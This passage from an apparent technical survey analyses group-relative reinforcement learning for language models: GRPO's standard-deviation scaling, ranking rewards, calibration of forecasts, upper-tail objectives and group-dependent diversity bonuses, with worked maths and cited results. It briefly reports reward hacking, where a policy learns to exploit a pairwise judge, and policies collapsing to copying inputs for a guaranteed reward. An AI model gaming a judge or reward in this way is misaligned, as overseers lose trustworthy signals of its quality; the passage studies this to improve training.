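An ablation by Niu and colleagues fits this explanation. They kept correct answers above wrong ones but shuffled the order within each class. Average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks was 36.3% with GRPO, 37.5% with the shuffled ranking and 38.0% with the Ranking Reward Model. The shuffled ranking therefore gave about 70% of the improvement with no information about which answers were better within each class. Niu and colleagues credit the strict priority for correct answers, but GRPO already gives correct answers higher advantages than wrong ones. The limit on advantages seems a better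 explanation, if it stayed in place during the ablation.

In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with hybrid RLRR averaged 65.9 on eight mathematics benchmarks and 64.8 on two logic benchmarks, compared with 62.9 and 54.3 with GRPO. DAPO, which discards silent groups, reached 64.2 and 63.3, so much of the improvement on logic could be achieved without ranks. RLRR's answers were about 5,000 tokens long, compared with 6,600 for GRPO, as expected given that its rewards favour short correct answers.

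If the benefit comes from silent groups, it should shrink as group size increases, because silent groups become rarer. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, RLRR led GRPO by 1.0 point with groups of eight and was level with groups of 16. But it led by only 0.4 points with groups of four, where silent groups should be most common, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

RLRR makes every group contribute to the update, but this doesn't mean that every contribution is useful. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) takes a more cautious approach with software-engineering agents. It compares attempts that had the same outcome, fits a score to each from the comparisons, and standardises the scores to $z_i$. The bonus is then

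$$u_i = \operatorname{sign}(z_i)\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\max(|z_i|-\delta,\,0)}{\tau}\right)$$

Any score within $\delta$ of zero earns no bonus, so training ignores differences too small to trust. Pure ranking has no such threshold.

### Better comparisons or better use of scores

Niu and colleagues' writing experiments separate the effect of converting a reward model's scores to ranks from the effect of changing the model that produces the ranking. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on WritingBench. Replacing an existing reward model's scores with ranks raised the result from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. Using the new Ranking Reward Model raised it to 81.3. Switching to ranks therefore added about one or two points, and changing the reward model added far more.

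Other methods obtain the ranking by asking a judge to compare responses directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about two responses and then names the better one. The usual way to get a score from such a judge is to take the probability it assigns to preferring a response over a single reference response. After written reasoning, however, this probability often collapses and becomes poorly calibrated. Ranking-based Reward Construction (RRC) ignores the probability and counts wins, in one of two ways:

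- **Within the group.** Each response's reward is proportional to the number of groupmates it beats, which takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight. If the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a correction step keeps the best-supported preferences and drops those that conflict with them.
- **Against anchors.** Each response's reward is proportional to the number of fixed responses, written by a reference policy, that it beats. The cost grows in proportion to the group size. If every response in a group beats every anchor, the group falls silent again.

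With an 8-billion-parameter judge and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasoned before answering, the results were:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 (chat) | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's probability | 35.8% | 41.2% |
| Wins within the group | 38.7% | 46.4% |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4% | 47.8% |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 48.6% |

Counting wins helped, but it also used more judgments per response than the probability baseline, so some of the gain probably comes from averaging out the judge's errors. Consistent with this, adding votes kept improving the results, with diminishing returns.

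In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument for agents that plan trips or write research reports. As a policy improves, its responses get similar scores, often between 0.8 and 0.9. In one example, rescoring the same response changed its score about as much as scores differed between responses in the group. ArenaRL runs a knockout tournament between the responses and spaces the rewards evenly by place. It then divides the rewards by their standard deviation, so its advantages are the same as GOPO's without the extra scale. On travel planning, ArenaRL won 41.8% of comparisons with a fixed set of baseline answers, while GRPO won 16.4%. This does not isolate the effect of ranking, because ArenaRL's judge received the agent's reasoning and tool calls, while GRPO's judge received only the final answers.

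Direct comparison can also make a policy better at pleasing the judge without making it more correct. In a preliminary experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a judge compared two solutions at a time, and the preferred one received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time. Comparisons trained the policy more efficiently towards the judge's preferences, but those preferences depended on more than correctness.

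## What ranked and rescaled rewards favour when scores are uncertain

When every response has a fixed score, ranking and dividing by the spread still give the best response in a group the largest advantage. But real scores often vary by chance, because tests can be flaky, tool calls can time out, and a policy that has settled on an approach still samples thousands of tokens that can go wrong. Which of two approaches scores higher can then change from one sample to the next, and the one that scores higher more often may have the lower average score.

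### More wins, lower average

Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in two styles. Style A always scores 0.60. Style B scores 0.65 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.585. The table shows B's expected advantage minus A's. A positive number means training moves towards B.

| Advantage | Policy uses almost only A | Policy uses almost only B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out mean subtracted | -0.015 | -0.015 |
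| GRPO, groups of eight | +2.12 | +1.13 |
| Ranks, from +2 to -2 | +1.60 | +1.60 |

Mean subtraction compares the averages, so it favours A. Ranking counts wins, and B beats A 90% of the time.

GRPO's result depends on the group size. If the policy almost always uses A, a group of eight that includes B usually has one B and seven A's. After division by the standard deviation, B's advantage is $+\sqrt{7}$ if it succeeds and $-\sqrt{7}$ if it fails. A loss of 0.60 then counts as much as a gain of 0.05, and B's advantage averages $0.8\sqrt{7}$, or 2.12, so training moves towards B. In a very large group with many responses in both styles, the divisor is nearly constant, so the style with the higher average reward also has the higher average advantage, and training moves towards A.

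Mean subtraction favours the right style, but only slowly, because the standard deviation of B's score is 0.195, 13 times the gap between the averages. The standard error of B's average falls to the size of that gap after about 170 B responses. Ranking gives a much clearer signal, but it favours the wrong style.

Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves the general result. The average update from comparisons follows the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself. With fixed scores this causes no lasting harm, because a higher score always wins and only policies that produce top-scoring responses are stable. (The path can still wander. In a random search over 200,000 cases, the best responses temporarily lost probability in 3.2%.)

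A strategy's score can vary even when an exact checker always gives the same text the same score. A language model that chooses a risky proof strategy in its first sentence still has to sample the rest of the proof, so the strategy's score depends on which proof it samples. Yu's guarantee that comparisons correctly rank the options at an intermediate step doesn't apply here, because it requires everything after that step to be deterministic.

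Preferring B is a mistake only if the scores accurately measure how bad a failure is. If a failed response deserved 0.20 instead of 0, B would average 0.605 and be the better style, and at 0.15 the two styles would tie. Reward models seldom measure failures that precisely, and Yu found that language-model judges were 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate when comparing outcomes than when scoring them one at a time. A developer therefore has to weigh more reliable judgments against losing information about how much better one response is than another.

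### Rare, severe failures

The loss of information matters most when failures are rare and severe. Yu gives an example in which one action always scores 0, and another scores 1 with probability 0.9 and -20 otherwise. The second averages -1.1, but comparisons favour it because it usually wins. Changing -20 to -20,000 would not affect the update. In a simulation of this choice, GRPO with division by the standard deviation also settled on the worse action in all 20 runs, while the undivided advantage led to the better one.

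GRPO's advantages have a limit that explains this. Suppose one response in a group of $G$ scores lower than all the others by $d$, and the others are equal. The mean is $d/G$ below the others' score, and the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{G-1}/G$. The failed response therefore gets

$$A = -\frac{d\,(G-1)/G}{d\sqrt{G-1}/G} = -\sqrt{G-1}$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of a failure from the advantage. If seven of eight responses get the same reward and the eighth gets a lower one, the eighth's advantage is -2.65 whether its style was slightly worse or it deleted a user's files.

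Subtracting the mean without dividing keeps the size of the penalty, but the penalty has no effect unless the policy fails during training. If a behaviour causes a disaster once in 100,000 uses and training samples it 64,000 times, there is a 53% chance that no disaster occurs. When one does occur, its huge negative weight can dominate the batch. Mean subtraction is right on average, but a developer worried about such failures would do better to test for them deliberately than to wait for them to appear in training.

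Judge errors also add randomness, but some kinds do little harm to comparisons. Yu shows that if errors occur mainly between nearly equal outcomes, clear differences keep almost their full weight. A bias towards the response shown first only adds noise, provided the order is unrelated to the responses. Errors that affect clear and close comparisons equally are worse. At a 25% error rate, they halve the signal, and in the experiments they made training collapse, while near-tie or position errors at the same rate had little effect.

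### When every response is bad

Comparing a response with its group also removes any absolute standard. The best of eight dangerous answers gets the same rank reward as the best of eight excellent ones. Even simple mean subtraction gives that dangerous answer a positive advantage.

In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often failed responses receive positive advantages. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge which of two solutions was correct. Rewards were 1 or 0.5 for choosing correctly and -1 or -2 for failing to, depending on the model's confidence. In one case, the model rated the wrong solution higher and received -1. The group's mean was -1.125, so this error had an advantage of +0.125. In a representative batch from early in training, 18% of responses were failures with positive advantages.

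Their method, Correctness-Relative Policy Optimization (CoRPO), uses the group mean or a fixed correctness threshold as the baseline, whichever is higher. The threshold was 0 in this task. A failed response therefore never gets a positive advantage, and the error in the example gets an advantage of -1.

For a policy that learns from its own fresh samples, Garg and colleagues' claim that GRPO inverts the desired signal is too strong. Making a mild error more likely relative to a severe one raises the expected score, and shifts shared by the whole group's advantages cancel on average. CoRPO barely changes the average update. In a group of eight, each response's score makes up only an eighth of the group mean, so using the threshold instead of the mean as the baseline can change the expected difference between two responses' advantages by at most an eighth of the difference in their scores.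 Any larger effect must come from noise in individual steps or from reusing old samples.

The reported effects are small and go in both directions. The table shows average accuracy over 16 attempts.

| Training task | Test task | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

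CoRPO scored about 1.5 points lower on its training task. On the other task, it gained about 1.5 points in one case and almost nothing in the second, so the evidence that it generalises better is weak.

Rewarding the least bad response is more dangerous when the samples don't come from the policy. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) considers a sampler designed to find low-scoring text so that training can suppress it. With REINFORCE and the sampler's average score as the baseline, training raises the probability of outputs that are bad but not the worst, and the policy quickly learns to produce them. The shared shifts no longer cancel because the policy did not generate the samples. A high baseline helps because it gives nearly all sampled text a negative weight.

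### Where GRPO's training settles

Most of the examples so far concern the direction of a single update. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) works out where training stops when GRPO's reward term balances its penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Vojnovic and Yun start with groups of two, where dividing by the standard deviation always gives the higher score an advantage of +1 and the lower one -1. GRPO with pairs therefore uses only which response scored higher, as do methods that learn directly from people's choices between two responses. They show that its reward term matches that of Nash learning from human feedback. Setting aside the penalty for leaving the reference model, Nash learning looks for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time.

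The penalty is also unusual. For each sampled response, GRPO adds $\beta$ times

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give the response. Averaged over the policy's own samples, this equals the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model. But GRPO differentiates the expression while holding the samples fixed, which gives a different gradient. With respect to the probability of one response, the derivative is $1-\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. Apart from a constant, this is the derivative of the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the reference model's samples instead. Vojnovic and Yun say it is unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this.

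To find the balance point, treat the probability of each response $y$ as a separate variable and let $a(y)$ be the response's expected advantage. At a stationary policy, every response that the policy still produces satisfies

$$a(y) - \beta\left(1-\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}\right) = \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ keeps the total probability at 1. Multiplying by $\pi(y)$ and summing over responses gives $\lambda=0$, because advantages within a group sum to zero. Solving for $\pi$ then gives

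$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1-a(y)/\beta}$$

Standard training on human feedback, which maximises the expected score minus an ordinary KL penalty, ends at

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

The two formulas treat bad responses differently. Suppose $\beta=0.04$, the default that Vojnovic and Yun cite from a popular training library. Under GRPO, a response that loses almost every comparison, so that $a$ is about -1, keeps about $1/26$ of its reference probability. For a response that scores 1 below the best, the exponential formula cuts its probability relative to the best by a factor of $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

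The formulas also respond differently to the size of a score gap. Suppose there are two possible answers and the reference model gives the better one 10% of the time. With $\beta=0.04$, the policy's final probability of giving the better answer is:

| Advantage and penalty | Scores differ by 0.03 | Scores differ by 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of two | 96% | 96% |
| GRPO, very large groups | 99.9% | 99.9% |
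| Mean-only, GRPO's penalty, very large groups | 23% | 96% |
| Mean-only, ordinary KL penalty, very large groups | 19% | over 99.9% |

The last row is the same as standard training on human feedback. Removing the division makes the size of the gap matter again, and changing the penalty restores the exponential formula. Changing only the penalty gives exponential weights on expected advantages, but in this example those advantages still don't depend on the size of the gap. Keeping the division with the changed penalty can also lead to more than one solution when groups are very large and the penalty is strong.

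In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation $\sigma$ is equivalent to replacing $\beta$ with $\beta\sigma$. As the policy concentrates on one answer, $\sigma$ falls and so does the effective penalty.

If the reference model uses styles A and B equally often, GRPO with groups of two ends with B in 98% of responses. Standard training ends with A in 59%, because the two styles' averages differ by only 0.015. These calculations ignore clipping and assume that training can set each response's probability independently. They also don't apply to the many runs that omit the penalty.

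### When honest forecasts stop paying

In the example of the two styles, chance affected each response's score independently, so a large enough group corrected which style GRPO favoured. Forecasting is different because one event determines the scores of the whole group.

Suppose a model must state the probability $x$ that an event will happen, and the true probability is $q$. A scoring rule gives a score of $S_1(x)$ if the event happens and $S_0(x)$ if it does not. The rule is proper if stating $x=q$ maximises the expected score. The logarithmic rule, with $S_1=\log x$ and $S_0=\log(1-x)$, is proper because its expected score, $q\log x+(1-q)\log(1-x)$, is greatest at $x=q$.

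Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that dividing by the group's standard deviation breaks this property. All the forecasts in a group concern the same event. If it happens, GRPO divides by the spread $\sigma_1$ of the values $S_1(x)$, and if it does not, by the spread $\sigma_0$ of the values $S_0(x)$. In a large group, this changes the weights on the two outcomes from $q$ and $1-q$ to $q/\sigma_1$ and $(1-q)/\sigma_0$. The forecast that maximises the rescaled score therefore has odds of

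$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma_1}$$

The ratio of the spreads follows from properness. Honesty is optimal at every $x$ only if $x\,S_1'(x)+(1-x)\,S_0'(x)=0$, so the slope of $S_0$ is $x/(1-x)$ times as steep as that of $S_1$. When a group's forecasts cluster around $x$, their spreads are proportional to these slopes, and the target odds become

$$\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{x}{1-x}$$

The target odds are the true odds multiplied by the odds implied by the model's current forecast. If the true probability and the forecast are both 70%, the target is 84%. Once the forecast reaches 84%, the target rises to 93%, and after that to 97%. Whenever the event is more likely than not, the target is above the current forecast, so training pushes the forecast towards certainty.

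Bereket and Leskovec first tested this with 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, each with its own true probability. The model was a simple table that chose a forecast from 1% to 99%. With GRPO, it learned to forecast 99% for every category with a true probability above 50% and 1% for every category below. Making several updates per set of samples hardly changed these forecasts, whether clipping was loose or tight.

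They then trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on results from a large gene-editing experiment. The model predicted whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. They trained it with the logarithmic rule and four responses per question, then tested it on genes it had not seen. The calibration error below is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

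| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiment | Accuracy, gene experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| Leave-one-out baseline | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

A developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem, because an overconfident forecast is still on the correct side of 50% just as often. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical harm, because Bereket and Leskovec evaluated GRPO at the late checkpoint that suited the other methods, to see where it converged. GRPO's score on validation data began to fall early in training, so stopping early would have limited the damage.

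They suspected that other proper scoring rules would have the same problem and found a similar bias with the Brier score, which penalises the squared error of a forecast. The derivation above supports their suspicion for any smooth proper rule with two outcomes, if the group is large and its forecasts are close together.

With three or more outcomes, the distortion can take other forms. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large groups the target for outcome $k$ is proportional to $q_k/\sigma_k$, ignoring the small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the true probabilities $q_k$ are 50%, 30% and 20%, and the standard deviation of the scores, $\sigma_k$, is twice as large when the first outcome occurs as when either other outcome does. The target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which is less confident than the true probabilities and makes the second outcome the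 most likely instead of the first.

Ye and colleagues trained a 106-billion-parameter model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search news articles and forecast events from a prediction market. In their comparisons, dividing by the standard deviation worsened the probability scores and left the accuracy of the top choice almost unchanged. The proof covers only how a model reports probabilities from evidence it already has, but the experiment suggests the problem persists when the model also gathers the evidence.

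When forecasts are ranked within a group, the highest ranks first if the event happens and the lowest ranks first if it doesn't. If the event has probability $q$, a forecast whose centred rank by size is $r$ gets an expected reward of $qr-(1-q)r=(2q-1)r$. Whenever $q$ is above one half, the highest forecast has the highest expected reward, regardless of the scoring rule. To get calibrated probabilities, a developer can subtract the mean and either leave out the divisor or use a single divisor for the whole batch, which hardly depends on how one event turns out.

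### A better average without a better best

Subtracting the mean keeps the goal of raising the average score, but some users want a single excellent result. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to propose research ideas. An automated system turned each idea into code and ran the experiment. One task was to improve a method for training a small model on mathematics. The reward was the small model's accuracy, or 0 if the code failed.

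Over 40 rounds of 256 ideas, the average reward rose from 0.253 to 0.343, but the best reward in each round showed no upward trend. The starting code scored 0.480. If every working idea had matched that score, raising the share of working ideas from 53% to 71% would have produced nearly all of the increase.

On a second task, speeding up the training of a small language model, the policy came to propose mostly two simple changes: swapping one normalisation layer for another, and averaging the model's weights over time. These made up 51 of 128 ideas at the start and 119 of 128 after 68 rounds. The policy's reasoning also became shorter, probably because ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run.

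The reward on this task strongly favoured safe ideas. It was 1 divided by the small model's loss. The starting code had a loss of 3.255, so an idea that ran and changed nothing earned 0.307. The best idea from a separate search with stronger models reached a loss of 3.141 and would have earned 0.318. Avoiding a failed run therefore raised the reward about 27 times as much as making the best improvement found. Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain the preference for safe ideas, because each run had a single prompt, so the divisor changed only the size of the steps.

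Common ideas also gain probability faster than rare ones. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy with one adjustable parameter for each outcome. If $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ and $a_i$ its reward minus the policy's average, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Suppose the average reward is 0.25. A safe idea earns 0.48 and makes up 40% of samples, while a breakthrough earns 0.60 and makes up 1%. Multiplying each idea's share of samples by its reward above the average gives 0.092 for the safe idea and 0.0035 for the breakthrough, so the safe idea's lead in probability grows. The breakthrough would catch up later, once the average approached 0.48, but only if the policy still sampled it.

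In Sinha and colleagues' equation, every $a_i$ is zero when all rewards are equal, so nothing changes. If some outcomes are worse, common good outcomes become more likely relative to rare good ones, but this drift slows as the worse outcomes disappear. The equation therefore supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that maximising the average inevitably leads to collapse, even among equally good outcomes.

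### Training for the upper tail

A trainer can instead give extra weight to the highest scores. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, do this in TTT-Discover, which trains a model on a single hard problem and keeps only the best solution. Before a penalty for leaving the original model, the advantage is

$$A(y) = \frac{e^{\beta R(y)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big]} - 1$$

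Here $\beta$ controls the emphasis on high scores and is unrelated to the penalty strength above. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes the objective as approaching the average score as $\beta$ nears zero and the maximum as $\beta$ grows. TTT-Discover sets $\beta$ separately for each group so that the weights have a KL divergence of $\ln 2$ from equal weights, the same as if half the group shared all the weight equally. For a group with scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.95, $\beta$ is about 6 and the top response gets 81% of the total weight before centring.

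Because $\beta$ adapts to the group, multiplying all the scores by 10 leaves the weights unchanged. TTT-Discover can therefore turn a trivial difference between scores into a full-sized update, a weakness it shares with GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested the method on writing a fast program for a graphics processor. Each configuration used 25,600 samples from the open model gpt-oss-120b. The fastest human-written program ran in 1,371 microseconds.

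| Training objective | Best time, building on earlier solutions | Best time, starting afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Upper tail, adaptive $\beta$ | 1,203 µs | 5,274 µs |
| Upper tail, fixed $\beta$ | 1,484 µs | not reported |
| Average score | 1,986 µs | 5,329 µs |
| No training | 2,061 µs | 5,352 µs |

The objective made a large difference only when the model could build on its earlier solutions. When every attempt started from scratch, the objective improved the best time by just 1%. The table appears to show one run per configuration, and a single best result depends heavily on luck.

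Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the choice of $\beta$. For scores between 0 and 1, let $P(\tau)$ be the policy's chance of scoring above a threshold $\tau$. The average score is the integral of $P(\tau)$ over all thresholds. Their method, TailRL, maximises the integral of the logarithm:

$$J = \int_0^1 \log P(\tau)\,d\tau,\qquad \nabla_\theta J = \int_0^1 \frac{\nabla_\theta P(\tau)}{P(\tau)}\,d\tau$$

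Under TailRL, a score threshold that the policy passes 1% of the time gets 100 times the weight it would have in the average score. TailRL's gradient is also the sum, over all $k$, of $1/k$ times the gradient of the expected best score among $k$ responses. For scores of 0 or 1, TailRL reduces to MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean score.

In a real group, each threshold has one unit of credit, which the responses that exceed it share equally. With scores of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.95, all four share the thresholds below 0.50, and the top response alone gets the credit for those above 0.55. Its weight before centring is

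$$\frac{0.50}{4}+\frac{0.02}{3}+\frac{0.03}{2}+0.40 = 0.547$$

This is 58% of the total, compared with 38% if the weights were the raw scores.

For the two styles from the start of this section, TailRL settles on a mixture. Let $b$ be the share of responses in style B. The chance of exceeding a threshold below 0.60 is $1-0.1b$, and the chance of exceeding one between 0.60 and 0.65 is $0.9b$. Leaving out the thresholds that neither style can reach, the objective is

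$$0.60\log(1-0.1b)+0.05\log(0.9b)$$

which is largest at $b=0.77$. Mean subtraction moves the policy to A alone and ranking to B alone. TailRL keeps both, which suits someone who will draw several responses and keep the best.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL by training a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to rewrite slow programs. The reward was the speedup, or 0 if the program was wrong, so copying the input guaranteed a reward of 1. Before training, 74.4% of the rewrites were wrong and only 2.1% were both correct and faster. With GRPO or a leave-one-out baseline, the model soon learned to copy the input, and the best of 1,024 attempts was no faster than the original. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts averaged a 7.7-fold speedup.

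TailRL also achieved the highest average reward in training, at 2.92 compared with just under 1 for the other two methods, so it did not sacrifice the average for the best result. The methods that aimed at the average got stuck on a solution with a poor average because they stopped sampling alternatives. Three runs per method support the result, though TailRL was still improving when training ended.

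On another task, clicking the right element in a screenshot, TailRL and the leave-one-out baseline had similar accuracy with a single attempt. But TailRL matched the baseline's 1,024-attempt success rate with only 8 attempts on a 3-billion-parameter model and 4 on a 7-billion-parameter model. The extra attempts are useful only if something can identify the successful one. In the programming task, TailRL's individual rewrites were wrong more often than the copies, so a user who received a single untested program would have been more likely to get a wrong one from TailRL.

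## When one response's reward depends on the others

Language models often repeat the same few answers when many would be acceptable. When Anschel, Shoshan and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT-4o to select one country from a list, it chose Japan 75% of the time (*Group-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Output Diversity in Large Language Models*). Ordinary reinforcement learning can make this worse by favouring good answers that are already common. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes this effect for GRPO.

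Developers have responded with rewards that depend on the whole group. A diversity bonus raises a response's reward when it differs from the others in its group. A distribution-matching reward favours answers that appear too rarely in the group, for example when a model should reproduce the spread of opinion in a survey. A best-of-k reward scores a set of k attempts by the best one. A relative length penalty lowers the reward of responses that are longer than the group's average.

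The proof that subtracting the group mean does no harm assumes that a response's reward doesn't depend on the other responses. When it does, each response affects the other responses' rewards, and therefore the baseline its own reward is compared with.

### What the group mean adds to the update

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, worked out what training then optimises. Let $r_i$ be the reward of response $y_i$, and assume that the order of the groupmates doesn't matter. Two averages describe the effect of a response $y$:

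$$\text{own}(y)=\mathbb{E}[r_1\mid y_1=y],\qquad \text{ext}(y)=\mathbb{E}[r_2+\dots+r_G\mid y_1=y]$$

The first is the expected reward of $y$. The second is the expected total reward of the other responses in the group when $y$ is in it. Economists call an effect on others an externality.

Suppose the aim is to raise the group's average reward, $J$. A change in the parameters changes the probabilities of all $G$ responses, so the gradient credits each response with the group's total reward:

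$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(\text{own}(y)+\text{ext}(y))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

With a leave-one-out baseline, the response's own reward averages to $\text{own}(y_i)$ and the baseline to $\text{ext}(y_i)/(G-1)$, so each response contributes on average

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\text{own}(y)-\frac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\Big]$$

Both formulas have the form $\text{own}+\alpha\,\text{ext}$. The true objective requires $\alpha=+1$, a baseline from outside the group gives $\alpha=0$, and a leave-one-out baseline gives $\alpha=-1/(G-1)$. Subtracting the group mean gives the same $\alpha$ as the leave-one-out baseline and only shortens the step. With an ordinary reward, $\text{ext}$ is a constant and drops out, so the usual guarantee holds.

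Anschel and colleagues argue that GRPO's gradient estimate stays unbiased with their diversity reward because the reward formula doesn't contain the policy's parameters. That condition is necessary, but the update must also pair each reward with the gradients of all the responses that influenced it. GRPO pairs a reward correctly only with the gradient of the response that received it.

A developer might reasonably want $\alpha=0$, which credits each response for its own reward with the groupmates held fixed. It is hard to see why anyone would want a negative $\alpha$, which makes a response more likely when it lowers its groupmates' rewards. Gao and colleagues call this a tournament because the differences between each response's reward and the mean of its groupmates' rewards sum to zero over the group.

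### Two good answers, alike or different

The problem is easiest to see in groups of two. Let the reward be $q_i(1+\lambda d)$, where $q_i$ is the quality of response $i$, $d$ is the distance between the two responses, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus. After subtracting the group mean, the first response gets

$$A_1=\tfrac12(q_1-q_2)(1+\lambda d)$$

The table uses $\lambda=2$. Its last column credits both responses with the pair's total reward minus a fixed baseline of 3.2.

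| Pair | Rewards | Minus the group mean | Pair's total minus 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two different answers, both of quality 0.8 | 2.4 and 2.4 | 0 and 0 | +1.6 and +1.6 |
| Two copies of one answer of quality 0.8 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0 and 0 | -1.6 and -1.6 |
| Different answers of quality 0.8 and 0.6 | 2.4 and 1.8 | +0.3 and -0.3 | +1.0 and +1.0 |

When the group mean is subtracted, two different good answers both get zero advantage, as do two copies of one good answer. The bonus matters only in the last row, where it triples the advantages from ±0.1 to ±0.3. It therefore speeds up the shift towards the single best answer in exactly the pairs that were diverse, and a larger $\lambda$ makes this worse.

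### The share of a bonus that survives

In larger groups, part of the bonus gets through. Suppose each response earns its quality $f(y)$ plus $\lambda$ times the share of its groupmates that differ from it. Let $D(y)$ be the chance that a fresh response differs from $y$. The response's own expected bonus is $\lambda D(y)$. It also counts for $1/(G-1)$ of the bonus of each of its $G-1$ groupmates, which adds another $\lambda D(y)$ to their total. Therefore, up to a constant,

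$$\text{own}(y)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(y)=f(y)+(1+\alpha)\,\lambda D(y)$$

The true gradient gives the bonus a weight of 2, while a group-mean baseline gives it $(G-2)/(G-1)$. The surviving share is

$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

This fraction is 0 in groups of two, 1/3 in groups of four and 3/7 in groups of eight, and it never reaches one half. For a bonus that depends on three responses at a time, less than a third remains. If the whole group shares one score, none of it remains at any group size, because every response has the same reward.

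A larger bonus can make up for the loss if the bonus is symmetric, meaning that both responses in a pair get the same amount from their comparison. The developer multiplies $\lambda$ by $2(G-1)/(G-2)$, which is 3 for groups of four and 7/3 for groups of eight, but no multiplier works for groups of two.

Quality-weighted diversity bonuses aren't symmetric. If each response's bonus is its quality times its distance from the others, a mediocre but unusual answer receives a small bonus but raises the bonuses of the good answers in its group. The true gradient credits the answer for this increase, while the group-mean baseline penalises it. A larger $\lambda$ increases both the answer's own bonus and this penalty, but can't turn the penalty into credit.

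The remaining error can still be small. Gao and colleagues calculated how the best available $\lambda$ compares with the exact gradient for graded qualities and continuous distances. The best $\lambda$ reached 11% of the achievable objective in groups of two, 89% in groups of four and 96% in groups of eight. Retuning $\lambda$ therefore works tolerably well at the usual group sizes, though the developer has to search for the right value.

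### Team-GRPO

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the group's total. Let $R(S)$ be the total reward of a set of responses $S$, scored as if $S$ were the whole group. The advantage is

$$A_i=R(\text{group})-\frac{G}{G-1}\,R(\text{group without } y_i)$$

The first term gives $\text{own}+\text{ext}$. The second doesn't depend on $y_i$, so it averages to zero like any independent baseline. The factor $G/(G-1)$ compensates for the smaller set.

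For example, suppose a group contains two copies of answer X and one answer Y, all of quality 0.8, and each response earns a bonus equal to the share of its groupmates that differ from it. Each copy of X earns 1.3 and Y earns 1.8, for a total of 4.4. Without Y, the two copies would earn 1.6 together, so Y's advantage is $4.4-1.5\times1.6=+2.0$. Without one copy of X, the remaining pair would earn 3.6, so each copy's advantage is $4.4-1.5\times3.6=-1.0$. The leave-one-out advantages are +0.5 for Y and -0.25 for each copy of X, one quarter as large, as expected from a surviving share of one quarter in groups of three.

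For rewards built from pairwise distances, the calculation reuses those distances and needs no more model calls. A judge that scores the whole set at once needs $G$ more calls per group. The updates are also noisier. In Gao and colleagues' calculations for a diversity bonus, the variance of the updates at matched scale was 1.1 to 2.1 times that of the leave-one-out method for groups of four or more, and 5.3 times for groups of three. Diversity is undefined for the single response left after removing one from a pair, so for pairs Team-GRPO subtracts an estimate of the pair's total based on the other response and the rest of the batch.

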